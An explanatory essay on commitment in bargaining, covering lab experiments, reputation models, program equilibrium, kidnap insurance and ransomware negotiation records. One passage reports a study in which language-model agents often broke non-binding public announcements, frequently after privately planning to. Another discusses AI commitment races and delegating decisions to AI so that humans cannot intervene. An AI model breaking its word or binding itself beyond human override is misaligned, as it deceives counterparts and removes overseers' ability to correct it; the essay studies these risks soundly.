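*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of strangers divided 12 euros. A proposer offered a split, and a responder accepted or refused it. After a refusal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, only the responder could make a binding commitment beforehand to a minimum share, and in another, both could.

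Responders committed to about half in both versions, and even closer to half when proposers could commit too, although self-interested responders should have committed to 10 euros. Proposers also committed to half, though they had nothing to gain by committing. By the late rounds, people lost almost no money to disagreement in either version, while refusals were still common in the ordinary game without commitments.

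That contradicts the more pessimistic models, but an even split is an obvious choice for strangers dividing money that neither had before. A firm that already owned the files is unlikely to think a gang deserves half their value. Chlaß and Miettinen also discuss a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders' commitments didn't change when they learned what the proposer had committed to. If people often ignore commitments they can see, committing first is less valuable than the theory implies, and collisions between commitments are more likely.

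### A reputation for stubbornness

Negotiators can also bargain hard without a commitment device by pretending to be someone who never gives way. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, assume that each side has a small chance of being obstinate. An obstinate negotiator always demands the same share, accepts anything at least as large and refuses anything smaller. All other negotiators are rational but can imitate the obstinate ones.

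When both sides can bind themselves and offers can follow each other quickly, bargaining becomes a war of attrition. A side that reveals that it is flexible soon has to concede everything its opponent has been demanding, so both sides hold out and hope the other will give in first. Once both sides have made their demands, there is only one equilibrium, and it involves delay.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006) gives simplified formulas. Suppose obstinate negotiators insist on 6 slices, each side has a 5% chance of being obstinate, and waiting reduces the value of a deal by about 10% a day. A side that concedes gets 4 slices. Waiting another day reduces their value by about 0.4 of a slice, but the side gets 2 more slices if the other concedes. Waiting is therefore just worthwhile if the other side concedes at a rate of about 20% a day, and in equilibrium each side does so.

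Talks then last two and a half days on average. A rational side can expect 4, so the two together lose a fifth of the pie to delay. Anyone still holding out after 15 days is obstinate, and the 0.25% of cases where both sides are obstinate never settle. If obstinate sides demand 9 instead of 6, the average delay grows to about 40 days and a rational side can expect only 1.

Abreu and Gul's obstinate type, a simplification of human irrationality, exactly describes a program with a fixed price. Suppose the threatener's side adopts such programs, raising its chance of being obstinate from 5% to 20%. The target then gives in immediately with 75% probability. There is less delay, and a threatener who only imitates such a program can expect 5.5 instead of 4, while the target can still expect 4.

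If targets respond by automating to the same extent, the advantage disappears. Both sides are back to 4, but permanent deadlock is now 16 times as likely, at 4%.

Patience also matters. If obstinate demands come in many sizes, delay vanishes as the chance of obstinacy shrinks towards zero, and each side's share becomes inversely proportional to how quickly it loses by waiting. A firm whose losses mount three times as fast as the gang's gets 2.5 slices out of 10. A chatbot that made it easier for the gang to keep many negotiations open would therefore improve the gang's terms, even if nobody mistook the chatbot for an obstinate bargainer.

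### More reliable commitment through software

In the pie game, each side has a reason to improve its commitment technology, even though both end up worse off once both have done so. Suppose each side's attempt to commit succeeds half the time, so each averages 3.75. If one side installs software that raises its chance to 75%, its average rises to about 4.13 and the other's falls to about 2.13. The other side then gains slightly by installing the same software. Both then average 2.19, and the chance of no deal has risen from 25% to 56%.

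Very reliable software could avoid waste if one side's commitment were visible before the other side made its own. The second side would then accept the share left to it, and there would be no deadlock, though the target of a threat may be the one left with that share. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when everyone must consent to a deal, efficient equilibria exist only if commitments are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. Even then, a wasteful equilibrium also exists. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient because the others can go ahead without a holdout.

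A language-model agent doesn't provide this kind of reliability just by announcing what it will do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six standard games. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement and then acted.

How often the agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but it did 61.9% of the time in a game where somebody has to volunteer to bear a cost. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, their private plans had usually already described the break. When the researchers mixed models in a group, some treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, and the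 resulting gaps in earnings lasted all ten rounds. An announcement from such an agent is therefore weak evidence of commitment, and two agents may disagree about whether it is a commitment.

### Commitment races

If the side that visibly commits first gains an advantage, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could lead AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought enough about the commitments they are making.

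The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats itself, unless it expects a reputation for weakness to do it more harm. Between two such agents, the first to commit can largely dictate what the second does. In Chicken, a driver commits by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do so at once, they crash.

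Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to what each agent has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not to clock time. An agent that works out its opponent's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, even if the opponent acts years later. Learning about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage, which gives a negotiator a reason to avoid it.

Kokotajlo argues that even an advanced AI may fail to foresee the crash and commit to something more sensible, because the race rewards committing early, when the agent knows least. Both agents would gain if both waited and learned more, but each does better by not waiting. Kokotajlo also gives reasons why AI systems may not avoid constant threats and ruinous fights as human societies seem to. People can rarely bind themselves for life, whereas a program can alter its code, and some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against or less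 concerned about their reputations. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately couldn't commit to it.

These arguments are about hypothetical agents, and Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one, but it does rest on a recognisable mechanism. *Open-minded updatelessness* discusses "updateless" agents, which roughly means agents that keep to the policy they would have chosen at the outset, whatever they learn later. Opponents who know this about an agent have less reason to pressure it, which gives it an advantage in a race. The worry is that early AI systems will adopt a crude version of this policy that copes badly with possibilities they hadn't thought of, and that the same rigidity that gives them the advantage will keep them from correcting the mistake.

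### Delegating in order to lose control

People can enter the same race by handing decisions to AI agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which increases the incentive to delegate. People who delegate to save time or money usually accept the loss of human control as a drawback, but here it would be their reason for delegating.

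A person who can override an automated system may still provide little protection. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. If operators tend to defer to the machine, their ability to override it doesn't make a threat empty, because the target can't count on them to use it.

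Hammond and colleagues recommend deciding in which settings AI agents may make commitments, and keeping people involved where the stakes are highest. They also suggest designing agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. The ability to renegotiate would reduce the harm from mistaken commitments but would also give the other side a reason to hold out. Identifiers for agents might also help, by letting honest ones build reputations. An agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to absorb the resulting losses and escape punishment.

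### Programs that read each other's code

Programs can also avoid the collision in a way people can't, because each can read the other's code before acting and make its own commitment depend on the other's. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither side could gain by replacing its own.

In the pie game with perfectly reliable commitment, each side could submit a program that takes 5 if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise commits to 9. Two copies split the pie evenly. A side that submits anything else faces a commitment to 9 and can get at most 1, so neither side has a reason to change.

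But the exact-copy rule is fragile. If two programmers write it with different spacing, neither program recognises the other, both commit to 9 and nobody gets anything. A more flexible program would have to work out what the other does, which may in turn depend on what the first does. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues propose a model of conditional commitments that avoids this circularity.

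Even when programs can read each other's code, their owners still have to bargain over the split. Two programs could just as well agree on 8 for the gang and 2 for the firm, with each committing to demand 9 if it meets an unexpected program. This is also stable, because the firm would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. Every other split that gives each side at least 1 is stable too. The programs can prevent a deadlock once the owners have settled on a compatible pair, but whoever publishes a program first may get the pair they prefer.

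A side that publishes its code must also prove that this is the code it will run. Hammond and colleagues mention cryptographic methods for verifying computations, and running an agent's code on test inputs before dealing with it. They add that mutual transparency between programs has yet to find practical applications. A criminal gang seems unlikely to adopt it early, because inspection that reassured its victims might also help the police.

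### Never giving in

The simplest commitment for a target is to refuse every threat. The earlier threatener with a machine demands 60, loses 5 by punishing a refusal, and makes 40.5 on average. If the target is certain to refuse, the threatener loses 5 on every threat. A threatener who knows this will leave the target alone, so the target is never punished for refusing.

The effect of a commitment to refuse depends heavily on whether the threatener knows about it. If threateners can't tell which targets have committed, they will keep threatening everyone until about 89% have, because until then the 40.5 they get from each of the others covers the cost of punishing the refusers. During that time, a target that always refuses loses an average of 79 per threat, compared with 51 for one that pays when paying is cheaper. The refusers bear that extra loss, while every target benefits from fewer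 threats. This is one argument for binding many targets at once, as a legal ban on paying tries to do. Hammond and colleagues note the same trade-off for a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice some lives to save more later.

Refusal also deters threats less when the threatener loses nothing by inflicting the harm, as with a ransomware gang. If the victim refuses, the threatener loses only the effort of the attack.

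#### Threateners who don't look

A refusal policy works by changing what the threatener decides to do. But a threatener can also commit to making and carrying out threats without checking the target's policy. The table shows the results for a target who would lose 100, with the threatener's result first.

| Target's policy | Threatener checks first | Threatener threatens regardless |
|---|---|---|
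| pays | 60, −60 | 60, −60 |
| refuses everyone | 0, 0 | −5, −100 |
| pays only those who threaten regardless | 0, 0 | 60, −60 |

If the target refuses every threatener, the threatener does best to check the target's policy before threatening, and no threats occur. But if the threatener will threaten regardless, the target does best to make an exception and give in, and the threatener collects 60. Both outcomes are stable. Each side wants the other to adapt, so the contest over policies has the same structure as the contest over slices.

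Defenders of refusal can reply that a threatener who never checks loses 5 every time it meets a firm refuser, so such threateners should become rare as refusers become more common. This reply is persuasive if threateners learn from their losses, but less so if they lose little by punishing or if a single threat can do irreparable damage before anyone learns.

DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds particular arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. The table supports that caution, because neither side can work out from rationality alone which of the two stable outcomes to expect.

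#### What counts as a threat

A machine that refuses threats needs a rule for recognising them. If it refused only threats in Schelling's strict sense, it would still pay a gang that has a buyer for the stolen data, because that gang already has a reason to sell and so is giving a warning. Gangs would then have a reason to find a buyer before making their demands. If the machine instead refused anyone who mentions a bad consequence, it would also reject an employee with a sound legal claim, or a supplier who will stop delivering if the firm doesn't pay its bills.

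A moral baseline, such as what the other party is entitled to do, avoids some of these errors. But people disagree about entitlements, and each side in a dispute may think it is the one resisting coercion. A different response is to adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives threats a harmless target. This tries to make the threatened harm matter less instead of making refusal firmer.

#### Two refusals that don't fit together

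Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that have each decided to resist and severely punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

The gap between the two standards can be small. Suppose two parties divide 10 units of a resource, and the first can use at most 4. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, which gives the first party 4 and the second 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets 2.86 of a possible 4 and the second gets 7.14 of a possible 10. If each party insists on the standard that favours it, they claim 11.14 units between them. If both strictly refuse to accept less, they lose all 10 units because their claims exceed the total by 1.14.

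*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* finds no convincing argument that most superintelligences would settle on the same idea of fairness.

A more promising reply is to refuse only some of the time. The first party can accept the demand for 7.14 with a probability just under 84%. The second party then averages slightly less than the 6 it would have got by asking for 6, so it gains nothing by asking for more, and the deal fails about 16% of the time instead of always. Under the same rule, the first party accepts larger demands less often, so a demand for 9 slices of a 10-slice pie that should be split evenly would succeed just under 56% of the time. This works only if the other side notices the odds and cares about them, so it doesn't help against a threatener who demands 9 regardless.

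The question is unsettled, as the history of one proposed solution shows. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent can resist the other side's influence simply by committing before it simulates the other side. Within days, in April 2025, its author added that the argument had a potentially fatal flaw. The post then made only the narrower claim that if two commitments overlap slightly, the method could stop the overlap from escalating into disaster.

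## How kidnap insurers and payment bans shape ransoms

People who bargain with kidnappers often have to follow rules set by insurers or governments. Insurers let their clients pay but try to keep the ransom small, while some governments ban payment. Both are trying to lower what the kidnapper expects to collect.

Kidnap-and-ransom insurance began in 1932, after the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby son. Early insurers repaid whatever a family had spent, according to a New York Review of Books review of two books on the trade, one of them Anja Shortland's *Kidnap*. In the mid-1970s Julian Radcliffe, a young London insurance broker, had the idea for Control Risks, a company that advises policyholders during negotiations. In *Held to ransom*, Shortland (2019), an economist, explains that insurers need hostages to come home safely but can't buy their safety with very large or very quick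 ransoms, because these would tempt more criminals into kidnapping.

### Hiding the family's limit

A kidnapper rarely knows the most a family would pay, so he has to estimate it from what he can see. Suppose a family can raise $100,000 itself and has another $1 million in kidnap insurance. If the kidnapper learns about the insurance, he has good reason to hold out for much more than $100,000. If he doesn't, the family can pay more without facing a higher demand.

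Policies therefore require secrecy. The standard American form, as quoted by the insurance magazine Rough Notes, obliges policyholders to "make every reasonable effort not to divulge the existence of this insurance". Employers don't tell their staff about the cover, so a hostage can't reveal it under pressure. By contrast, when guerrillas in Argentina seized Jorge Born, an executive of his family's grain company, and his brother in the 1970s, Born knew the company's finances and negotiated the price himself. The company paid $60 million, which is still the largest ransom in a conventional kidnapping.

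Who negotiates also affects the kidnapper's estimate. Shortland recommends having a relatively poor party negotiate, such as the family or a struggling subsidiary, unless the kidnappers already know what the hostage is worth. The New York Review of Books describes a case in which this failed. In 2011, Somali pirates took the crew of a Danish-owned ship, the *Leopard*. The owner claimed to be nearly bankrupt, and the pirates cut their demand from $10 million to $6 million. Then Danish media revealed that the owner was a multimillionaire. The demand rose to $15 million and later to $35 million, and the crew waited 839 days for a settlement of $6.9 million.

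When insurance reimburses a ransom instead of funding it upfront, a family's plea of poverty is easier to believe. Under *Multinational Choice*, a kidnap policy form, the insurer repays ransom that the policyholder has already paid. The family has to find the cash first, so it is usually telling the truth when it says that raising money takes time. Crisis consultants can't promise the insurer's money either. The London P&I Club (2025), which insures shipowners, tells policyholders that its consultants have no authority to agree anything about the insurer's liability.

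### Small steps towards a known price

Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) quotes one of Shortland's Mexican cases. Kidnappers demanded $1 million for a company owner and threatened to mutilate him. The insurer's consultant knew that earlier cases in the area had settled for around $100,000, and remarked that "we have yet to actually receive an ear". The hostage's brother, the only person who spoke to the kidnappers, said the firm was short of cash and offered $40,000, then raised the offer in smaller and smaller steps. After 16 days the hostage's wife pawned her engagement and wedding rings, which brought the total to $99,814, and the kidnappers accepted.

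A family can show a kidnapper where its offers will end by making each increase smaller than the last. Suppose it offers $40,000, then $70,000, $85,000 and $92,500 in successive weeks, with each increase half the one before. The kidnapper can see that the offers will never pass $100,000. If holding the hostage costs him $5,000 a week, he gained by waiting for the last increase of $7,500, but he would lose money waiting for the next one of $3,750. He does best to settle at $92,500. If the family had kept adding $15,000 a week, he would have had no reason to settle.

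The opening offer has to suit the local market. Where recent cases have settled for about $10,000, an offer of $5,000 is a good start, but where they have settled for $100,000, the same offer may insult the kidnappers and lead them to hurt the hostage. Agreeing too fast is also dangerous. Knowledge at Wharton's *Risky Business* reports cases in which a family quickly accepted the initial demand and the kidnappers then treated the money as a down payment.

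*The Price of a Life*, the bargaining chapter in Shortland's book, explains that haggling alone isn't enough because kidnappers release a hostage only when they think they have extracted the maximum. The family therefore has to send psychologically painful signals that its money has run out, such as pawning the rings.

An experienced kidnapper presumably knows that professionals follow this routine whether or not the family has more money. It can still work because he also knows that the next family's negotiator will stop at about the same price. He may therefore learn more from the shrinking offers about the going rate than about this family's limit, and he has little to gain by holding out for more.

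Kidnappers test a family's limit with silence, threats and abuse, which negotiators call "wringing the towel dry". Shortland's rule is never to reward these tactics. If a family adds $10,000 after each threat, the kidnapper learns that a threat earns $10,000 and will make more and worse threats. The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business* adds that families will have to endure threats anyway, so they may as well set a lower limit and hide some of their resources.

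Proof of life, such as an answer that only the hostage could give, mainly helps the family judge whether the kidnapper can keep the promise to release the hostage. The kidnapper can't if the hostage is dead, or in a "virtual" kidnapping, where criminals demand a ransom for someone they haven't abducted. By insisting on proof before raising its offer, the family also shows that it won't pay merely because it is frightened. If it pays separately for the proof, as some families in the Wharton article did, the kidnapper learns that the family has money to spare and is in a hurry.

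### Protecting the next victim

A family that overpays gets its relative back but makes things worse for later victims. Shortland recommends a ransom that lets the kidnappers just break even. She reports that for many years pirates in the Niger Delta returned hostages within a week for around $10,000, and warns that a larger offer would have put more people at risk and made ransoms harder for the uninsured to afford.

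Each insurer would still like to settle its own cases quickly and leave the others to hold the price down. Shortland's *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2016) argues that the Lloyd's of London insurance market solves this problem by acting as a private regulator. Around 20 competing syndicates there underwrite or reinsure all kidnap insurance. They use standard contracts, follow the same procedure for resolving cases, and exchange information about ransoms. If a syndicate lies to the others or leaks what they share, they can shut it out.

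Hostages come home in more than 97% of the cases that professional negotiators handle, compared with about 90% of all kidnappings. The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* cites Shortland's estimate that hostages in kidnappings for money face a 9% risk of death during negotiations without insurance and 2% with it. But insured hostages are mostly employees of large organisations or members of rich families, and their captors may also be more professional, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the negotiators.

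### What delay was worth in Algiers

Historical records give a better estimate of how patience affects the price. *Pirates of the Mediterranean* (Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy, 2018) studies 22 Spanish missions to Algiers that ransomed 4,680 captives of the Barbary pirates between 1575 and 1692. Juan Antonio Sandier, for example, had been a captive for 15 months when a mission bought his freedom in 1667 for 160 pesos, 50 of which had been sent specifically for him. Slave owners didn't know how much money the negotiators had for any particular captive. The negotiators had instructions to delay and to pretend not to be interested in the captives they most wanted.

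Delay should lower the price, as a small example shows. Suppose an owner thinks the Spaniards value a captive at either 100 pesos or 40, with equal probability, and that waiting for the next mission reduces each side's gain from a deal by a tenth. If they refuse his price now, he will conclude that they value the captive at 40 and ask for 40 next time. Negotiators who value the captive at 100 would then gain 60, which is worth 54 to them today, so they won't pay more than 46 now. The owner can ask for 46 and then 40, which earns him about 41 on average in today's terms. If waiting halved the gains instead, these negotiators would pay up to 70 now. Delay is convincing evidence of a low valuation because negotiators who value the captive more lose more by waiting.

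In a simple comparison, each extra year in captivity was associated with a ransom only about 1% lower. But the Spaniards may have waited longest for captives whose owners had set the price too high, which would hide the effect of waiting. To address this, Ambrus and colleagues used delays caused by distance. If a captive's home was far from the ports and cities where the missions were based, news of the capture and money for the ransom both took longer to travel. Owners couldn't tell these delays from deliberate ones.

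By this method, an extra year in captivity cut the ransom by roughly 6 to 8%, though plausible values for the basic version range from about 4% to 14%. Being a year older at capture lowered the ransom by only about 1%, so ageing can't explain most of the effect. The result was similar, at 7.9%, among the 876 captives for whom the researchers could account for money sent from home. The method assumes that distance affected ransoms only through delay. Ambrus and colleagues support this by showing that families who lived further away didn't send less money.

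For someone like Sandier, another year of slavery would have saved about 12 pesos. The estimates also cover only captives the missions eventually ransomed.

Ambrus and colleagues then fitted a bargaining model to the prices. They estimate that the Spaniards kept 54% of the possible gains from trade, the owners got 32%, and delay destroyed the other 14%. In a simulation where the owners could commit to a single take-it-or-leave-it price, the owners' share rises to 45%, the Spaniards' falls to 36%, and the loss grows to 19% because some captives never go home. In the small example, an owner who would never take less than 100 makes 50 on average instead of 41, but half the captives stay in Algiers. A ransom program that never lowered its price would also increase its operator's share and leave more ransoms unpaid, provided its targets believed the price was final.

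### Why cyber insurers have found it harder

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, brought together 25 specialists in kidnapping and ransomware to compare the two. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, which Shortland wrote with two colleagues, reports that kidnap insurers have effective negotiation norms, but that cyber insurers had not agreed on best practice or found tactics that lower ransoms, especially where a gang has stolen data. MacColl, in *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, also notes a lack of clearly defined negotiation protocols.

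One difficulty is keeping insurance secret. A kidnapper has to get information out of a hostage, but a ransomware gang has already been inside the firm's computers and may have copied its accounts and insurance policy. SecurityWeek reports that RUSI found gangs use stolen policies to set higher demands, though RUSI thinks it is an overstatement to say that they deliberately target insured firms.

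Delay also usually costs a firm more in a ransomware attack than in a kidnapping. A firm can usually keep working while kidnappers hold one of its employees, but it may have to stop when it loses its files. If an attack costs a firm $100,000 a day, 16 days of haggling, as in the Mexican case, would cost it $1.6 million. That is more than the $900,000 it would save by bargaining a $1 million ransom down to $100,000. An insurer that covers lost business has the same reason to hurry. In King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware*, Shortland recalls that insurers paid the early, small ransoms without question because they put business continuity first.

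That may have been sensible for each insurer, but it taught gangs to expect payment. Cyber insurers had no equivalent of Lloyd's to stop them. RUSI describes a growing, competitive market that had not developed institutions to put the common good ahead of self-interest. The specialists also agreed that the kidnap protocols couldn't serve as a model for handling ransomware.

### A negotiator who sold his clients' limits

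In the United States, a ransomware gang paid a negotiator to reveal his clients' limits. From April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice, Angelo Martino negotiated for five victims while giving the BlackCat gang their insurance limits and negotiating positions, without his clients' or employer's knowledge. CyberScoop reports that his employer was DigitalMint and that the five victims paid a combined $75.3 million. Martino pleaded guilty and received a 70-month sentence (Holt, 2026, *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*).

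The $75.3 million doesn't measure the value of the leak, because nobody knows what the victims would have paid a gang that had to guess. The Algiers example gives some idea of how much a limit can be worth. An owner who doesn't know whether the Spaniards value a captive at 100 or 40 makes about 41 on average. If a traitor tells him, he can ask for exactly that amount each time and make 70, about 70% more. (This assumes that he makes all the offers, which gives him the most he could gain from the information.)

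The gang clearly thought the information was worth buying, but it is harder to establish how much it paid. The journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports that the US government seized more than $10 million in cryptocurrency and other assets from Martino, including a food truck and a luxury fishing boat. Some of those assets may have come from other crimes, since Martino also joined two other security specialists in attacking companies directly.

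Knowing a firm's insurance limit may be especially useful to a gang. The limit shows roughly how much money is available and that much of it would come from the insurer, which gives the firm less reason to resist.

### Forbidding payment

When a state forbids ransom payments, it commits on the target's behalf not to pay. Criminal penalties discourage payment, and freezing a family's bank accounts is meant to make it impossible, much like a time lock on a vault. In 1991, Italy made it a crime to sell kidnap insurance or to negotiate or pay a ransom, and allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of a victim's family or employer.

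Italian families responded by not reporting kidnappings and by arranging to pay abroad. In 1993, Colombia passed a law inspired by Italy's, and people there also began negotiating in secret. The authorities can freeze a family's accounts only if they know about the kidnapping, and the family can often hide it from them.

Penalties for paying a ransom have a similar weakness. Suppose a family would pay up to $100,000 and thinks paying carries a one-in-five chance of a $50,000 fine. The expected fine is $10,000, so the law lowers the most the family would pay only to $90,000. If the law also stops the family from hiring a professional negotiator, the ransom could go up.

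Evasion also makes deterrence hard to measure. The official number of kidnappings falls if kidnappers give up or if families stop going to the police, so a drop after 1991 would not by itself show that the Italian law had worked.

There is better evidence that large payments attract kidnappers. In Hong Kong, the wife of the property tycoon Teddy Wang paid $11 million for his return in 1983. Kidnappers took him again in 1990, and she paid $60 million, but he never came back. Shortland writes in *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* that when governments pay terrorists millions of dollars, new kidnappings reliably follow. Governments are poor at keeping ransoms down because they can't plausibly claim to lack the money. If high ransoms cause kidnappings, a ban that stopped everyone from paying should prevent some kidnappings, but we can't infer from this what a partial ban does.

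The policy of making no concessions to terrorists is a partial ban in practice. The United Nations forbids transfers of money to designated terrorist groups, but several European and Asian governments have paid anyway. Shortland reports that terrorists often torture or kill hostages from countries that refuse to negotiate, to raise the pressure in parallel negotiations. Unlike in the earlier examples, punishing a target that will never pay earns the threatener money, because other targets are watching and pay. A government's refusal may therefore not protect its citizens while other governments pay.

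Private negotiators can also work around bans on paying terrorists. They are usually allowed to pay ordinary criminals, so some deliberately avoid finding out which kind they are dealing with. When a Somali told British negotiators that he represented the "commercial arm" of the jihadist group al-Shabaab, they had to tell him that this arm wasn't separate enough from the group for them to pay him.

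In July 2025, after a public consultation, Britain's Home Office said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, including hospitals, councils and schools, from paying ransomware demands. Under the proposal, other organisations would have to notify the government before paying.

A gang can easily tell a council from a private firm, so this commitment would be more visible than a family's private decision to refuse. But a gang loses nothing by leaving a hospital's files locked, and it may doubt that ministers would enforce the ban while patients were at risk. It could attack more private firms instead. The duty to notify relies on victims to report themselves, as Italy's asset freeze largely did.

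### What a software negotiator could copy

These records concern human negotiators, so what they imply for software is a matter of inference.

A program could easily copy the signs of patience. It doesn't panic when a gang makes threats, and it can keep raising its offer by smaller and smaller amounts for weeks. But the firm it represents still loses money every day, and a gang that knows this may doubt that the firm can wait. The schedule of offers could also reveal the final offer. If each rise is half the one before, a gang that knows the rule needs only the first two offers, $40,000 and $70,000, to work out that the program will stop at $100,000. The program would be safer aiming at the going rate, as kidnap negotiators do, so that the gang learns nothing about what this firm could pay.

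Limited authority is simple to program, but a ceiling helps only if the gang believes that nobody at the firm will raise it.

The best way to keep a policy limit secret is probably to withhold it from the program, as with an employee who isn't told about the insurance. The program can't leak a limit it doesn't have, but it would have to ask a person before making a large offer, so the negotiation would be less automated. Giving it the limit would be riskier than telling a human negotiator, because Martino could betray only his own clients, while a flaw in widely used software might expose every firm that relied on it.

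Other parts of the practice depend on people. The pawned rings were a useful signal because giving them up hurt, whereas a program can write about pawned rings without giving anything up. Lloyd's keeps its members honest by threatening to exclude them from a small community where they have careers and reputations. *The Price of a Life* treats distrust on the hostage's own side as a problem as important as the kidnappers. Relatives who believe a higher offer would bring the hostage home sooner may suspect the negotiator of caring more about the insurer's money than about the hostage. Somebody has to persuade them to wait while the kidnappers threaten a person they love, and they may find that advice harder to accept from software.

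## What ransomware negotiation records show about fixed and flexible demands

Early ransomware issued its demands automatically, and people took over the bargaining later. CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, encrypted the files on personal computers and demanded 400 dollars or euros from every victim. *We wait, because we know you* (Hack and Wu, 2021) contrasts that flat price with more than 700 negotiations between two later gangs and their victims. In the first set, from 2019, 116 of 681 victims paid an average of about $401,000. In the second, from late 2020 and early 2021, 15 of 105 paid an average of $2.4 million.

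The average payment to the 2019 gang was about a thousand times CryptoLocker's price. This suggests that fixed prices had been costing criminals a lot of money, but gangs had also moved from home users to companies. Home users would not have paid $401,000 even if they could negotiate. Gangs that attack companies can spend weeks inside a network, and Ryan and colleagues note that they often wait until they can reach the backups before encrypting anything. A company in that position has far more to lose, so it would probably have paid more under a fixed price too.

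Low prices may also have caused the rigidity. Ryan and colleagues point out that haggling with many victims over small ransoms would not have been worth the effort. (That would change if a chatbot could do it for almost nothing.)

Even in the early years, some gangs would bargain if asked. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) reproduces the results of a test in which an employee of the security company F-Secure told four gangs that the price was too high. Cerber's operators refused to lower their demand of $530. Jigsaw's cut theirs from $150 to $125, Shade's from $400 to $280, and CryptoMix's from $1,900 to $635.

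A fixed rule can also set more than one price. Hack and Wu reproduce a Chinese gang's price list, which charged $3,000 per computer for up to nine computers, $1,500 each for 10 to 49, and so on down to $260 each for 5,000 or more. If the lower rate covered every computer, nine cost $27,000 and ten cost $15,000, so a victim with nine locked computers could have saved $12,000 by adding a tenth to the order. A person selling the keys might notice this, but a program applying the list would charge the lower price anyway.

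### Why victims paid high demands more often

The most detailed records come from *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025). It combines police files with those of a company that helps firms respond to attacks, covering 481 successful attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023. A separate dataset contains 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 gangs. The paper divides each attack into six stages: whether the gang is willing to negotiate, whether the victim makes contact, whether the gang offers a discount, how large the discount is, whether the victim pays, and what happens afterwards.

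Victims paid in 119 of the 481 attacks, or about 25%. They paid more often when the gang made a high demand and then offered a discount than when it made a low, fixed demand, which is the paradox in the title. Payment was especially rare when the gang demanded less than €10,000 and would not negotiate.

Meurs and colleagues attribute this mostly to which victims remain at each stage. Gangs tend to set fixed prices in cheap, automated attacks on anyone with weak security, and to negotiate with victims that look rich enough to be worth the time. Victims that can recover without paying then drop out, often without writing to the gang. Of the 87 attacks the study sorts by size of discount, 62 (71%) ended in payment. The victims in all 87 had already chosen to negotiate, so comparing them with everyone who received a fixed demand exaggerates the effect of flexibility.

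The size of the discount also seems to matter less than one might expect. Victims paid in 14 of 16 cases with a discount of up to 25%, but in only 10 of 17 cases with a discount above 75%. This is probably because gangs cut their prices furthest for the victims who were least willing to pay, not because large discounts put people off.

Firms that could restore everything from backups were far less likely to negotiate or pay, while partial or ruined backups did not clearly help compared with having none. Insured firms were no more likely to pay than others, but they got smaller discounts. Firms that hired a response company negotiated more and got discounts more often, but their discounts were no larger.

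Another reason the low payment rate doesn't prove that fixed prices failed is that a seller who can't tell customers apart often makes the most money at a price most of them refuse. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues asked 149 people at a campus celebration at the University of Kent, mostly alumni and local residents, how they valued their files. They estimated that a gang charging everyone the same price would make the most by asking for about £950. Only about 10% would pay, but the gang would make an average of £99 per victim. At £150, more than 40% would pay, but the average would fall to about £60.

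The 481 attacks are a convenience sample, made up of the cases the researchers could get. Large and regulated firms are more likely to go to the police, and only firms that can afford specialists hire them. The records are also getting old. Mishcon de Reya's *Why ransomware resilience is replacing negotiation* (2026) describes falling payment rates and gangs that seek larger sums from fewer victims.

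### LockBit and its more flexible rivals

Comparing gangs that all attacked organisations removes part of the targeting problem. Four gangs account for two-thirds of the transcripts.

| Gang | Transcripts | Median opening demand | Average discount | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akira | 61 | $390,000 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Conti | 32 | $1,040,000 | 40.9% | 31.2% |
| REvil | 20 | $2,750,000 | 34.9% | 35.0% |
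| LockBit 3.0 | 45 | $1,400,000 | 7.7% | 6.7% |

LockBit's average discount is low partly because most of its victims got no discount, and some of them may have left before the gang could offer one. But in the 31% of talks where LockBit did negotiate a price, the average discount works out to roughly a quarter, compared with at least half for the other three gangs by the same calculation. LockBit therefore does seem to have bargained more rigidly than the others.

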